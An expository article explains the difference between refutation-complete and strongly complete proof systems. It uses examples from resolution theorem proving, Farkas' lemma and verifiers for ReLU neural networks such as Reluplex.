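# Refutation-complete and strongly complete proof procedures in neural network verification

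## What a verifier is asked, and two meanings of a complete proof system

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing can only sample that region. Programs that look for such proofs are called verifiers. Much of their theory comes from automated theorem proving, including the word "complete", which logicians use in several senses. A proof system is refutation-complete if it derives a contradiction from every set of premises that cannot all be true together. It is strongly complete if it derives everything that follows from its premises. Verifiers work by assuming that the network violates the property somewhere and trying to derive a contradiction. Refutation completeness is therefore the sense that bears on their verdicts, and strong completeness would guarantee much more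 than a verdict.

### Networks as functions

A feed-forward network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, one layer at a time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the values of layer i as a vector

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where training has fixed the matrix of weights W_i and the vector of biases B_i, and where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) acts on each entry separately. (In most networks the last layer goes without the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative.) A ReLU with a positive input is active and passes that input on unchanged. With a negative input it is inactive and returns 0. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The trouble is the number of possibilities, since n ReLUs allow up to 2^n patterns of active and inactive.

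The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to be a smaller replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the advice with the lowest score is the one to follow.

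A typical property of these networks constrains both the input and the output. For example, if the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. Writing such a property takes some knowledge of aviation.

A classifier gives each input a label, usually the index of the classifier's largest output. It is locally robust at an input x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. Katz and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. At one of their five test points, Reluplex found an input with a different label within distance 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025.

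### From a property to an UNSAT query

Both kinds of property have the form "if the input satisfies φ_in, then the output satisfies φ_out", which is how *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) states the general problem. A counterexample is an input that satisfies φ_in but whose output does not satisfy φ_out. The query is a single set of constraints made up of the network's equations, φ_in, and the negation of φ_out, so its solutions are the counterexamples. The query is SAT if it has a solution, which means the property is violated, and UNSAT if it has none, which means the property holds. Newcomers tend to reverse the labels because UNSAT is the desired result.

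The field's shared formats follow the same convention in different notation. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) defines a query as a triple ⟨f, P, Q⟩ of a network, a set of inputs and a set of outputs, where Q contains the *bad* outputs, the opposite of φ_out. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, also reads its specification files as descriptions of counterexamples. Those files use a query language called VNN-LIB, which had no formal semantics until Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) gave it one in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Under that semantics, a query is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the inputs makes every assertion true. Version 2.0 also requires each query to declare whether its numbers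 are real numbers or a machine type such as 32-bit floating point. The definitions below use real numbers.

Negating a property can turn an "and" of conditions into an "or". Robustness for a classifier with ten classes requires the right label's output to be at least as large as each of the nine others. The negation is true if at least one of those nine is larger, so a verifier that handles only "and" has to run nine queries, one for each output.

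### A running example

The smallest network that shows all of this has one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

For positive x the second term is 0 and y = x. For negative x the first term is 0 and y = −(−x) = x again. The network computes the identity in a roundabout way. It comes from Katz and colleagues, who describe it as returning its input unchanged, although the equation they print for the output adds the two ReLUs and so gives |x|. (Their worked example uses only inputs from 0 to 1, where the two agree.)

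Take as the property y ≤ x + 1/4. With p and n as names for the two ReLU outputs, the query is:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- p = max(0, x)
- n = max(0, −x)
- y = p − n
- y > x + 1/4

It is UNSAT because y = x turns the last line into 0 > 1/4. A verifier is not given y = x, so it has to derive the contradiction from the two ReLUs.

The last line is a strict inequality because the property fails exactly when y is greater than x + 1/4. Many tools accept only ≤ and ≥. Katz and colleagues omit strict inequalities for simplicity and point to extensions of simplex that handle them. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) also omits them, remarking that most properties of networks do not need them.

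Suppose the tool tests y ≥ x + 1/4 instead. This looser query has all the solutions of the exact one, plus the ties, where y = x + 1/4. If it is UNSAT, so is the exact query, and the verdict "holds" is correct. A SAT answer doesn't prove a violation, because the solution may be a tie. In the running example, the slack of 1/4 rules out ties, and both queries are UNSAT. Without the slack, the property is y ≤ x, which is also true of this network. The exact query y > x has no solution, but every input in [−1, 1] satisfies y ≥ x, so a tool that tested y ≥ x would report a violation of a true property.

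Another repair has the opposite flaw and can exclude genuine counterexamples. Marabou is a verifier without strict comparisons, so CAISAR, a platform that passes queries to several verifiers, sends it y ≥ c + ε, for some small ε, in place of y > c, according to a comment in CAISAR's source code (on Frama-C's code server). The query then excludes any counterexample whose output lies strictly between c and c + ε, and UNSAT shows only that y < c + ε. The correctness proof in *DNNV* (2021), a framework that translates properties for different verifiers, assumes that strict inequalities can be converted into non-strict ones. This is reasonable for floating-point numbers, since each except the largest has a next larger neighbour, but on the real numbers no single ε works for every network.

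Ties also matter for robustness. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) count an input as safe when the right label's output is *among* the largest, so a tie is safe. The sample query that Roy and colleagues reprint from the older version of VNN-LIB uses the condition Y0 ≤ Y1, which makes a tie a counterexample. Two verifiers could give different answers about the same network only because they treat ties differently.

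### Entailment, derivability and completeness

The step from "the property holds" to "the query is UNSAT" is an instance of a general fact of logic, and the definitions of completeness use the same vocabulary as that fact.

A set of premises Γ entails a formula φ, written Γ ⊨ φ, if φ is true in every case in which all the premises are true. We then call φ a consequence of Γ. For a network, a case is an assignment of real numbers to the variables. Let Γ be the first four lines of the running example. Then Γ ⊨ y ≤ x + 1/4. Entailment depends only on whether the formulas are true in each case, not on whether anyone has a way of finding out.

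Derivability is about finding out. Given a fixed set of inference rules, φ is derivable from Γ, written Γ ⊢ φ, if finitely many applications of the rules lead from Γ to φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, a formula true in no case, such as 0 ≥ 1/4. So Γ ⊨ ⊥ is another way of writing that Γ is unsatisfiable. A system of rules is then

- sound if, for every Γ and φ, Γ ⊢ φ implies Γ ⊨ φ (it derives only consequences);
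- refutation-complete if, for every Γ, Γ ⊨ ⊥ implies Γ ⊢ ⊥ (it derives a contradiction from every unsatisfiable set);
- strongly complete if, for every Γ and φ, Γ ⊨ φ implies Γ ⊢ φ (it derives every consequence).

Strong completeness implies refutation completeness, and the proof is one substitution: put ⊥ for φ in the last line.

The converse, that every refutation-complete system is complete, holds for the systems taught in most logic courses, so people can wrongly assume that it holds in general. The textbook of the Open Logic Project treats "every consistent set of sentences has a model", which is a statement of refutation completeness, as equivalent to completeness. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford give the argument. Suppose Γ ⊨ φ but φ is not derivable from Γ. Then Γ together with ¬φ is consistent, so some case makes all of Γ true and φ false, which contradicts Γ ⊨ φ. The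 step to consistency is valid only if the system lets one drop the assumption ¬φ and conclude φ whenever Γ and ¬φ together lead to a contradiction. Ordinary systems allow this as proof by contradiction, but systems designed for machines often do not, because their rules only combine formulas already present. Resolution, the best known of them, is refutation-complete but cannot derive the weaker statement "p or q" from the premise p.

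For a yes-or-no question, a refutation-complete system is as useful as a strongly complete one. *The Completeness Theorem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Colorado, states that Γ ⊨ φ exactly when Γ ∪ {¬φ} ⊨ ⊥, and verifiers rely on this equivalence. It holds because a case that makes Γ and ¬φ true together is a case in which the premises are true and φ is false, and entailment means that there is no such case. So a sound and refutation-complete system can confirm any consequence φ whose negation it can express, as long as somebody supplies φ first.

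Because of that condition, Reluplex cannot directly compute how far an input can move before the network changes its advice, which is what Katz and colleagues wanted to know. Each run checks only whether one distance proposed by the user is safe, such as 0.05 or 0.025. For another of their test points, a series of runs showed that the answer lay between those two values.

Logicians also define completeness for valid formulas, often called weak completeness. A formula φ is valid, written ⊨ φ, if it is true in every case without any premises, and a system is weakly complete if it derives every valid formula. Strong completeness implies weak completeness, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *SC Completeness* notes, because Γ can be empty. Weak completeness implies neither strong completeness nor refutation completeness. For example, a system for propositional logic that has all the valid formulas as axioms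 and no rules is weakly complete, but it cannot derive "q" from "p" and "if p then q", or a contradiction from "p" and "not p". Refutation completeness does not imply weak completeness either, because a system that only derives ⊥ from unsatisfiable sets derives nothing from the empty set. Verification papers do call a property "valid" when it holds of a network, but they mean that it follows from the network's equations, which serve as premises.

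### Rules, search and stopping

All of these definitions guarantee that a derivation exists, but not that a program will find it. In *Studies in the Completeness and Efficiency of Theorem-Proving by Resolution*, Kowalski (1970) distinguishes an inference system (the premises and the rules, also called a calculus) from a search strategy (an algorithm that generates derivations in some order), and calls the pair a proof procedure. The inference system is refutation-complete if every unsatisfiable set has a derivation of a contradiction that a machine can recognise. The proof procedure is refutation-complete if it eventually generates such a derivation for every unsatisfiable set.

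A complete system with a bad search can fail to be a complete procedure. For example, the rules of simplex always permit a derivation that ends in SAT or UNSAT, but a program that chooses badly among the permitted steps may cycle forever. Implementers therefore have to impose a selection strategy that makes it stop (Bland's rule is a common one). A search may also skip many derivations that the rules allow and still give a complete procedure, provided that it keeps at least one proof of every theorem it is meant to prove.

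Refutation completeness requires nothing of a procedure when the premises are satisfiable, so the procedure may run forever looking for a contradiction that doesn't exist. A decision procedure is stronger because it stops with the right answer on every input in its class. Kowalski's definitions are always relative to such a class, and he mentions procedures that are incomplete for a whole language but complete for a decidable part of it. Claims of completeness for neural network verifiers are restricted in the same way when they cover only ReLU networks.

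The program that people run may also lack the guarantees proved for the procedure. Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex calculus is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but they ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed. They checked the accumulated rounding error and acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

### Three uses of "complete" among verifiers

Katz and colleagues call their calculus complete because every query has either a refutation or a witness. They define a refutation as a tree of derivation steps in which every branch ends in UNSAT, and a witness as a tree with at least one branch that ends in SAT. Because the calculus is sound, an UNSAT query cannot have a witness, so it must have a refutation. This half of the definition is what logicians call refutation completeness. The other half, that every SAT query has a witness, has no counterpart in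 the logical definition. Their proof also gives a strategy that reaches a refutation or a witness in finitely many steps, which the definition does not require.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier, which may answer "true", "false" or "unknown", complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. For a procedure, this is refutation completeness, because it requires the answer UNSAT to every UNSAT query. The definition resembles strong completeness when written in symbols (if Γ ⊨ φ, the verifier reports φ), but here φ is part of the question and always states that the network keeps its label throughout a given neighbourhood. The definition sets no condition for false properties. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that searches for adversarial inputs by trial, and answers "true" when it finds none, is therefore complete (if it runs the network as deployed), although it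 is unsound. Similarly, in logic, a system that derives ⊥ from everything is refutation-complete. A claim of completeness is therefore of little use unless the tool is also known to be sound.

The team behind PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, uses "complete" in yet another sense. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team calls the tool complete for ReLU networks because it will always return true or false, given enough time. A decision procedure must also give the right answer, and the team has a separate word for this. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) calls PyRAT "correct" because it declares a property verified or falsified only when this is mathematically certain. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes much the same distinction between a sound algorithm, which produces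 only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and a complete one, which produces a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time. Most people in the field use "complete" in this sense. A sound tool that is complete in this sense also meets the definition of Szász and colleagues, but a tool that meets their definition may never settle a false property.

That promise holds only "given enough time", and the time needed can be very long. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, and a verifier that split on every ReLU of an ACAS Xu network might have to check up to 2^300 cases. Reluplex did far better than that in practice, but it still took a total of about 110 hours to check the property about the distant aircraft on the 41 networks where it finished, and it timed out on the other four.

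None of the three definitions describes strong completeness. In the running example, the strongest fact about the output is that y = x. A verifier can be complete in all three senses and still offer no way to obtain that equation unless the user has already guessed it.

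## What resolution can and cannot derive

Resolution refutes every unsatisfiable set of clauses, but it derives only some of what a satisfiable set entails. J. A. Robinson published it in 1965 as an inference rule for computers. It works on clauses. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is an atomic statement or its negation. For example, let a be "the input of the first ReLU is positive" and b the same statement about the second. The clause ¬a ∨ ¬b then means that the two inputs are not both positive, which is true of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in the running example. Some verifiers record such clauses during a search. The premises are a set of clauses that must all be true together.

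### The rule and its refutations

The rule takes two clauses that disagree about one literal L and joins what is left of them:

from C ∨ L and D ∨ ¬L, derive C ∨ D.

Resolution derives the clause C ∨ D, called the resolvent, from the parent clauses C ∨ L and D ∨ ¬L. The rule is sound because, if both parents are true, C must be true when L is false and D must be true when L is true. The resolvent of L and ¬L is the empty clause □. A clause is true only if at least one of its literals is true, so □ is always false and serves as the contradiction ⊥. A derivation of □ is called a refutation.

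Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf (1997), in *Foundations of Inductive Logic Programming*, illustrate the rule with a teacher who notices that a pupil is missing. She knows that absent pupils are ill or lazy and that ill people don't go shopping, and she has seen this pupil come out of the candy shop. As clauses about the pupil:

- ¬school
- school ∨ ill ∨ lazy
- ¬ill ∨ ¬shopping
- shopping

The first two clauses give ill ∨ lazy. Resolving that with the third gives lazy ∨ ¬shopping, and the fourth then gives lazy.

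Robinson proved that resolution derives □ from every unsatisfiable set of clauses. For clauses built from finitely many atoms, we can see why by removing the atoms one at a time. To remove an atom p, we discard any clause that contains both p and ¬p, since it is always true, add all resolvents on p, and then delete every clause that mentions p. If some assignment satisfied the remaining clauses, we could extend it to p unless one deleted clause, C ∨ p, was true only when p was true, and another, D ∨ ¬p, only when p was false. But then C and D would both be false, and so would their resolvent C ∨ D, which we kept. An unsatisfiable set therefore stays unsatisfiable after each removal, so once all the atoms are gone, it must contain □.

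With n atoms there are at most 3^n clauses to consider, because each atom occurs plain, negated or not at all. A program that keeps resolving until no new clauses appear must therefore stop, and when it does, it has decided whether the original set is satisfiable.

Clauses in first-order logic may also contain variables, and P(x) then means that P is true of every object. Before resolving, the rule substitutes terms for variables so that the two literals match. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf show that resolution also needs factoring, which merges literals in a clause that a substitution makes identical. Without factoring, resolution cannot derive □ from the contradictory clauses P(x) ∨ P(y) and ¬P(u) ∨ ¬P(v), because resolving two-literal clauses on one literal each always leaves two literals. Factoring shortens the clauses to P(x) and ¬P(u), which resolve to □.

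### Consequences out of reach

Resolution cannot derive A ∨ B from the single premise A, even though A entails it, because the rule needs two clauses with opposite literals. Adding premises that don't mention B would not help, because every literal in a resolvent comes from its parents.

Given A, resolution can still confirm A ∨ B without deriving it, by refuting its negation. The negation is the pair of clauses ¬A and ¬B. A resolves with ¬A to give □, and ¬B isn't used.

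The missing clause is a weaker version of one that resolution already has. One clause subsumes another if, perhaps after a substitution for its variables, all its literals occur in the other. So A subsumes A ∨ B, and P(x) subsumes P(f(x)). The subsumption theorem states that this accounts for everything resolution misses, apart from tautologies:

if a set S of clauses entails a clause C, and C is not a tautology, then resolution derives from S some clause D that subsumes C.

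Char-Tung Lee proved a version of this theorem in his 1967 dissertation, and Kowalski gave it its present name three years later. Fermüller (2000) corrects the wording of Lee's result in *Implicational Completeness of Signed Resolution* and describes the result as less well known than refutation completeness. The theorem has to exclude tautologies because B ∨ ¬B follows from any premises, even ones that don't contain B.

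Resolution is complete for consequence finding. Two small additions make it strongly complete for clauses, meaning that the system derives every clause the premises entail. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf define a "deduction" as a resolution derivation followed by one subsumption step, and they also count every tautology as deducible.

### From a refutation to a derivation

One way to prove the theorem is to start from a refutation and modify it. *Resolution and Logical Consequences* (Kossen, 1990) does this with a proof that can also be followed as a procedure. Take two of the teacher's clauses, school ∨ ill ∨ lazy and ¬ill ∨ ¬shopping, and let C be the consequence school ∨ lazy ∨ ¬shopping ∨ rich.

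1. Add the negation of C to the premises, as the separate facts ¬school, ¬lazy, shopping and ¬rich. The set is now unsatisfiable.
2. Simplify the premises with these facts. Delete any premise that the facts make true, and strike out of the others every literal that the facts make false. This leaves ill and ¬ill.
3. Refute what is left. Refutation completeness guarantees that this is possible, and here it takes one step.
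4. Put the struck literals back and repeat the same steps. Resolving school ∨ ill ∨ lazy with ¬ill ∨ ¬shopping gives school ∨ lazy ∨ ¬shopping.

The result subsumes C, and "rich", which the premises never mentioned, has dropped out.

The recipe works in general because the simplified premises contain none of C's atoms. The refutation never resolves on such an atom, so the literals we put back, which all belong to C, pass from parents to resolvents. The final clause, which used to be □, therefore contains only literals from C. If the premises are consistent, this clause can't be empty, since resolution is sound. If they are inconsistent, resolution derives □ from them directly, and □ subsumes every clause. If one of the premises already subsumes C, no derivation is needed.

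For clauses with variables, Kossen needs two more theorems. Herbrand's theorem gives a finite unsatisfiable set of variable-free instances, to which the recipe applies. The lifting lemma then turns the derivation from those instances into a derivation from the original premises.

Kossen thus uses refutation completeness to prove the subsumption theorem. The proof in the other direction is much shorter. If a set of clauses is unsatisfiable, it entails □, so by the subsumption theorem resolution derives a clause that subsumes □. The only such clause is □ itself. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf call the two theorems equivalent in the sense that each can be used to prove the other.

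### Strategies that refute everything and lose consequences

Despite this equivalence, not every refutation-complete form of resolution finds all consequences. The last step of the recipe repeats a refutation with extra literals in it, which works only if the system still allows those steps. Unrestricted resolution always does, but it allows so many steps that a search soon becomes impractical, so theorem provers restrict it. A restriction may allow every step of a refutation without the extra literals but forbid the same steps once the literals are restored.

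P1 resolution is one such restriction, which requires at least one parent in each step to be a positive clause, meaning a clause without negated literals. For example, the premises ¬a ∨ b and ¬b ∨ c entail ¬a ∨ c, but neither premise is positive, so P1 resolution can't take a step, and neither premise subsumes ¬a ∨ c. P1 resolution is still refutation-complete because making every atom false satisfies any set without positive clauses.

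For P1 resolution, Kossen proves a weaker theorem that covers only positive consequences. If C is positive, the literals put back into the clauses are all positive. A parent that was positive in the refutation is therefore still positive in the derivation, so every step is still a legal P1 step.

*A Note on Linear Resolution Strategies in Consequence-Finding* (Minicozzi and Reiter, 1971) studies linear resolution, in which every step after the first must use the clause that the previous step produced. Linear resolution is complete for consequence-finding, and the paper shows that it remains complete under some further conditions on which clauses it may reuse. Fixing an order on the atoms can make it miss consequences. Under the paper's A-ordering, each step must resolve on the highest-ranked atom in the current clause, and this finds a given consequence if the atoms of that consequence rank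 lowest. For the premises ¬a ∨ b and ¬b ∨ c, an order with b at the top gives ¬a ∨ c. An order with b at the bottom gives nothing, because the highest atom is then a in one premise and c in the other, and no clause contains the opposite literal. Finding all consequences would require trying all orders, although any single order is enough for refutation.

Their C-ordering loses consequences outright. It keeps the literals of the current clause in a row and always resolves on the rightmost one. What remains of the other parent joins the row at the right-hand end, except for literals that the row already contains. Their example has four premises:

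p ∨ x ∨ y, q ∨ x ∨ ¬y, q ∨ ¬x ∨ y, p ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y.

The four premises together entail p ∨ q, because if p and q are both false, the premises rule out all four combinations of x and y. Starting from the clause p, x, y, resolving on y with the second premise gives p, x, q. The derivation cannot continue from there, because the rightmost literal is q and no premise contains ¬q. Resolving with the fourth premise instead gives a tautology, which the strategy forbids. The other starting clauses fail in the same way.

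The refutation does go through once we add ¬p and ¬q to the premises:

1. p, x, y with q ∨ x ∨ ¬y gives p, x, q.
2. With ¬q, this gives p, x.
3. With q ∨ ¬x ∨ y, this gives p, q, y.
4. With p ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y, this gives p, q, ¬x.
5. With the clause from step 1, this gives p, q.
6. With ¬q, this gives p.
7. With ¬p, this gives □.

The clause p ∨ q does turn up at step 5, but only because step 2 had used ¬q to get past the obstacle.

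Minicozzi and Reiter think the loss is a good sign. If a strategy finds all consequences, it doesn't really exploit the fact that a theorem prover needs to derive only □, and it is probably less restrictive than it could be. By this measure, the C-ordered strategy is the best of those they compare, since it is the only one that can be used only for refutation. Their argument seems reasonable, though they call the measure rough and give no running times. A stricter strategy leaves fewer steps to choose from, but its shortest proof may be longer.

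Relaxing the ordering can restore the lost consequences. *Consequence-Finding Based on Ordered Linear Resolution* (1991) adds a "skip" rule, which lets a derivation keep the current literal for the final clause instead of resolving it away. This makes ordered linear resolution complete for consequence finding again. In the seven steps above, the derivation would skip q at steps 2 and 6 and p at step 7. The skipped literals form p ∨ q, and the derivation never needs ¬p or ¬q.

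Input resolution requires every step to use one of the original premises. In *The subsumption theorem for several forms of resolution*, Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf (1996) report that the subsumption theorem fails for input resolution, even when there is only one premise. (A clause with variables can resolve with a renamed copy of itself.) A single non-empty clause is always satisfiable, so there is no refutation to find, and input resolution can fail only by missing other consequences. Some published work in inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain data, had assumed that the theorem holds in the single-premise case, and this puts some of its results in doubt. The theorem does hold for linear resolution and for SLD resolution, which is the basis of the programming language Prolog and handles only clauses with at most one positive literal.

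Two resolution strategies can be equivalent for finding refutations but not for deriving consequences. C. L. Chang proved that a set of clauses has an input refutation exactly when it has a unit refutation, in which every step uses a clause with a single literal. Minicozzi and Reiter show that only one direction holds for consequences. If unit resolution derives a clause, input resolution derives that clause or a stronger one, but the converse fails. From the premises ¬a ∨ b and ¬b ∨ c, input resolution derives ¬a ∨ c in one step, whereas unit resolution derives nothing because neither premise has a single literal.

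### Checking consequences and generating them

Generating consequences helps when nobody knows which one to propose. Kossen gives the example of a small knowledge base about a vehicle. According to its rules, a four-wheeled vehicle is a car, a two-wheeled one is a bike or a motorcycle, one with an engine is a car or a motorcycle, one without an engine is a bike, and no vehicle is of two types at once. The vehicle in question has two wheels. If a user asks whether it is a bike, or whether it is a motorcycle, the system can't confirm either. Resolution without a question derives that it is one or the other and that it is not a car. Each consequence comes with its own derivation, which Kossen regards as a better explanation than a refutation of its negation.

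One can shorten the list by discarding every clause that another derived clause subsumes. For clauses without variables, resolution with this deletion terminates and leaves exactly the minimal consequences, those that no stronger consequence subsumes. Kossen lists eight of them for the vehicle but omits a ninth, "If it is a motorcycle, it has an engine". This clause follows in one step from "it has an engine or it is a bike" and "it is not both a bike and a motorcycle", and none of the eight subsumes it. With variables, there may be no minimal consequences at all, because some clauses have an endless series of ever stronger clauses above them.

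The result for clauses without variables is older than resolution. Hooker (1988), in *Generalized Resolution and Cutting Planes*, calls the minimal consequences prime implications. He credits W. V. Quine with proving in the 1950s that essentially the same procedure generates all the prime implications of a consistent set. Refutation completeness can then be proved by adding a new atom z to every clause. The new set is consistent, because making z true satisfies it, and it entails z exactly when the original set was inconsistent. In that case z is a prime implication, so the procedure must generate it.

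Generating every minimal consequence of a set of clauses can take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose the premises are the clause y₁ ∨ … ∨ y₂₀ and the twenty clauses ¬yᵢ ∨ xᵢ. Replacing any subset of the y's in the long clause with the corresponding x's gives a minimal consequence, so these 21 premises have at least 2^20, or more than a million, minimal consequences. Checking any one of them by refutation takes at most 40 steps.

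The number of consequences also depends on the language. Hooker extends clauses to statements such as "at least two of these literals are true" and writes them as inequalities between variables that are 0 or 1. The clause a ∨ b becomes a + b ≥ 1, and ¬a ∨ b becomes (1 − a) + b ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2b ≥ 1, and dividing by 2 and rounding up gives b ≥ 1, which is the resolvent. (Proofs about ReLU networks add inequalities too, but their variables are real numbers, so rounding is not allowed.)

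In this richer language, the premises x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 entail x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. Resolution can't derive this, because no variable occurs both plain and negated. Hooker therefore adds a second rule, which here sums all three premises, divides by 2 and rounds 3/2 up to 2. He proves that the two rules together generate every prime implication. The second rule is needed only for deriving consequences, since his extended version of resolution is enough to check whether a set is consistent.

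### Where checking by refutation fails

The system must be able to express ¬φ, which is trivial when φ is a clause without variables, since its negation is a list of single literals. Negating a clause with variables turns "P(x) for every x" into "P fails for some object", and a new constant can name that object. Other formulas have to be converted into clauses after negation. Hooker notes that the result can be exponentially long, but that a conversion that introduces new variables can run in linear time.

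Infinite sets of premises are a more serious obstacle. In first-order logic, every unsatisfiable set of clauses has an unsatisfiable finite subset, but this can fail when the variables must be real numbers. For example, no real number x satisfies x ≥ n for every whole number n, but the largest n in any finite set of these premises satisfies that whole set. A finite derivation can use only finitely many premises, so a sound system can't derive a contradiction here. Therefore, no sound system with finite derivations is refutation-complete or strongly complete for infinite sets of premises about real numbers.

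A conclusion can follow from infinitely many constraints without following from any finite number of them. This cannot happen in a single verification query, because a network has finitely many equations and a property adds finitely many more. It can happen when someone tries to establish a property through a series of queries. Suppose a verifier proves for the identity network that y ≤ x + 1/4, then y ≤ x + 1/5, and so on. Together these results entail y ≤ x, but no finite number of them does.

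Restricting the inputs to a closed, bounded region such as [−1, 1] removes part of the difficulty. If all premises are non-strict inequalities between continuous functions of the input, every unsatisfiable set has an unsatisfiable finite subset, by the Heine–Borel theorem. ReLU networks are continuous, but the series of queries still fails because the negation of y ≤ x is the strict inequality y > x.

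Properties of the form "for every input there is some …" cause a different problem, even with finitely many premises. Let f be the identity network of the running example, and take the property that for every x in [−1, 1] there is some z in [−1, 1] with f(x) + f(z) ≤ 0. This is true because z = −x always works. Its negation is that for some x, *every* z gives f(x) + f(z) > 0. A plain query can't express this, because it only tests whether some assignment satisfies all the constraints. If we drop the "every" and look for an x and a z with f(x) + f(z) > 0, the answer is SAT, for example with x = z = 1. That is not a counterexample, because z = −1 still works for x = 1. An UNSAT answer would have proved the property, but by showing that every z works for every x, which is more than the property requires.

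One way around this is to supply a formula for z. With z = −x, the property becomes f(x) + f(−x) ≤ 0 for every x, and its negation is an ordinary query about two copies of the network. An UNSAT result then proves the original property, but a SAT result shows only that this formula for z doesn't work. Properties that contain only "for every" don't have this problem, even if they compare two inputs, because their negation is a query for a single pair.

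Theorem provers for quantified Boolean formulas, whose variables are only true or false, face the same difficulty. *SLQR for QBF Theorem Proving* explains that a model of such a formula is a tree instead of a single assignment, because the right value for a "there is" variable may depend on the "for every" variables before it. Many methods from ordinary theorem proving therefore don't transfer easily, although the paper does adapt one form of linear resolution. For ReLU networks with rational weights, properties of this kind are still decidable in principle, because a program can eliminate quantifiers one by one in linear arithmetic over the real numbers. But verifiers would need a different procedure to do this, since they search for a single satisfying assignment.

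## Theorems for ReLU networks: linear arithmetic with case splits

A query about a ReLU network consists of linear constraints and ReLUs. For the linear constraints, the rule corresponding to resolution on clauses is to multiply some of the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them. The second rule is a case split on whether a ReLU is active or inactive, which makes the ReLU linear in each case. Together, the two rules refute every UNSAT query. With small additions, they also derive every linear inequality that follows from a network's equations.

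### Farkas' lemma

Take a finite system of inequalities a₁·v ≤ b₁, …, a_m·v ≤ b_m, where v is the list of variables and each aᵢ is a list of coefficients. Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, is the following equivalence:

the system has no solution if and only if there are multipliers λ₁, …, λ_m ≥ 0 with which the left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides add up to a negative number.

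The sum is then a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1, and the list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. An equation counts as two opposite inequalities, so its multiplier may have either sign.

If there is a certificate, there is no solution. To prove the converse, that every unsolvable system has a certificate, we remove the variables one at a time, as we removed atoms from clauses in the proof for resolution. Each inequality that contains the variable x is either a lower bound or an upper bound on x. We pair every lower bound with every upper bound, so that x ≥ y + 1 and x ≤ 3 − z give y + 1 ≤ 3 − z, and then drop the inequalities that contain x. If the remaining system has a solution, then every lower bound on x is at or below every upper bound, so we can choose a value of x that satisfies them all. An unsolvable system therefore stays unsolvable. Once all the variables are gone, only comparisons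 between numbers remain, and at least one of them must be false. That false comparison is a non-negative combination of the original inequalities, because each pairing adds positive multiples of two inequalities.

The affine form of the lemma is about consequences:

if the system has a solution and entails c·v ≤ d, then some non-negative combination of its inequalities is c·v ≤ d₀ with d₀ ≤ d.

For example, x + y ≤ 3 and x − y ≤ 1 entail x ≤ 5. Adding half of each inequality gives x ≤ 2, and loosening the constant gives x ≤ 5.

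The proof starts from a refutation. Add the negation, c·v > d, to the system. The result has no solution, and removing variables works for strict inequalities as well, so some combination is contradictory. It must use the negation, since otherwise the original system would contradict itself. Scale the combination so that the negation has multiplier 1, and then take the negation out. The rest adds up to c·v on the left and to at most d on the right. (Kossen's recipe for resolution works in much the same way.)

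Linear combination is therefore complete for consequence finding when the premises have a solution. Adding a rule for loosening the constant makes it strongly complete for non-strict linear inequalities.

When the premises are inequalities with no solution, we also need the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. For example, x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0 together entail every inequality, including z ≤ 0, but no combination of them contains z. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, and loosening the constant then yields only statements such as 0 ≤ 5. Resolution doesn't need this extra rule because the empty clause subsumes every other clause. Proofs about networks do use it, because a case split can produce cases that no input belongs to.

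### Adding the ReLUs

Let b be the input of a ReLU and f its output. The constraint f = max(0, b) is equivalent to

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0).

Both halves are linear, and their overlap at b = 0 is harmless. A case split makes two copies of the problem and adds a different half to each. If both copies lead to a contradiction, so does the original. Splitting on all n ReLUs gives at most 2^n leaves, each a linear system. If the query is UNSAT, every leaf has a Farkas certificate, so linear combination with case splits is refutation-complete for these queries.

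To derive consequences, we also need a merge rule, which lets us derive an inequality in the original system if we have derived it in both copies. Suppose a network's equations and input bounds entail c·v ≤ d. Then the constraints at every leaf entail it too. If a leaf has a solution, the affine form of Farkas' lemma provides a derivation, and if it has none, any inequality follows. Merging then carries c·v ≤ d back to the root. The enlarged proof system is therefore strongly complete for non-strict linear inequalities.

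Proving a consequence that contains an "or" may require further splits. In the running example, every input satisfies "x ≤ −1/2 or y ≥ −1/2", but neither inequality holds throughout the case x ≤ 0. We can prove the full statement by splitting that case again at x = −1/2.

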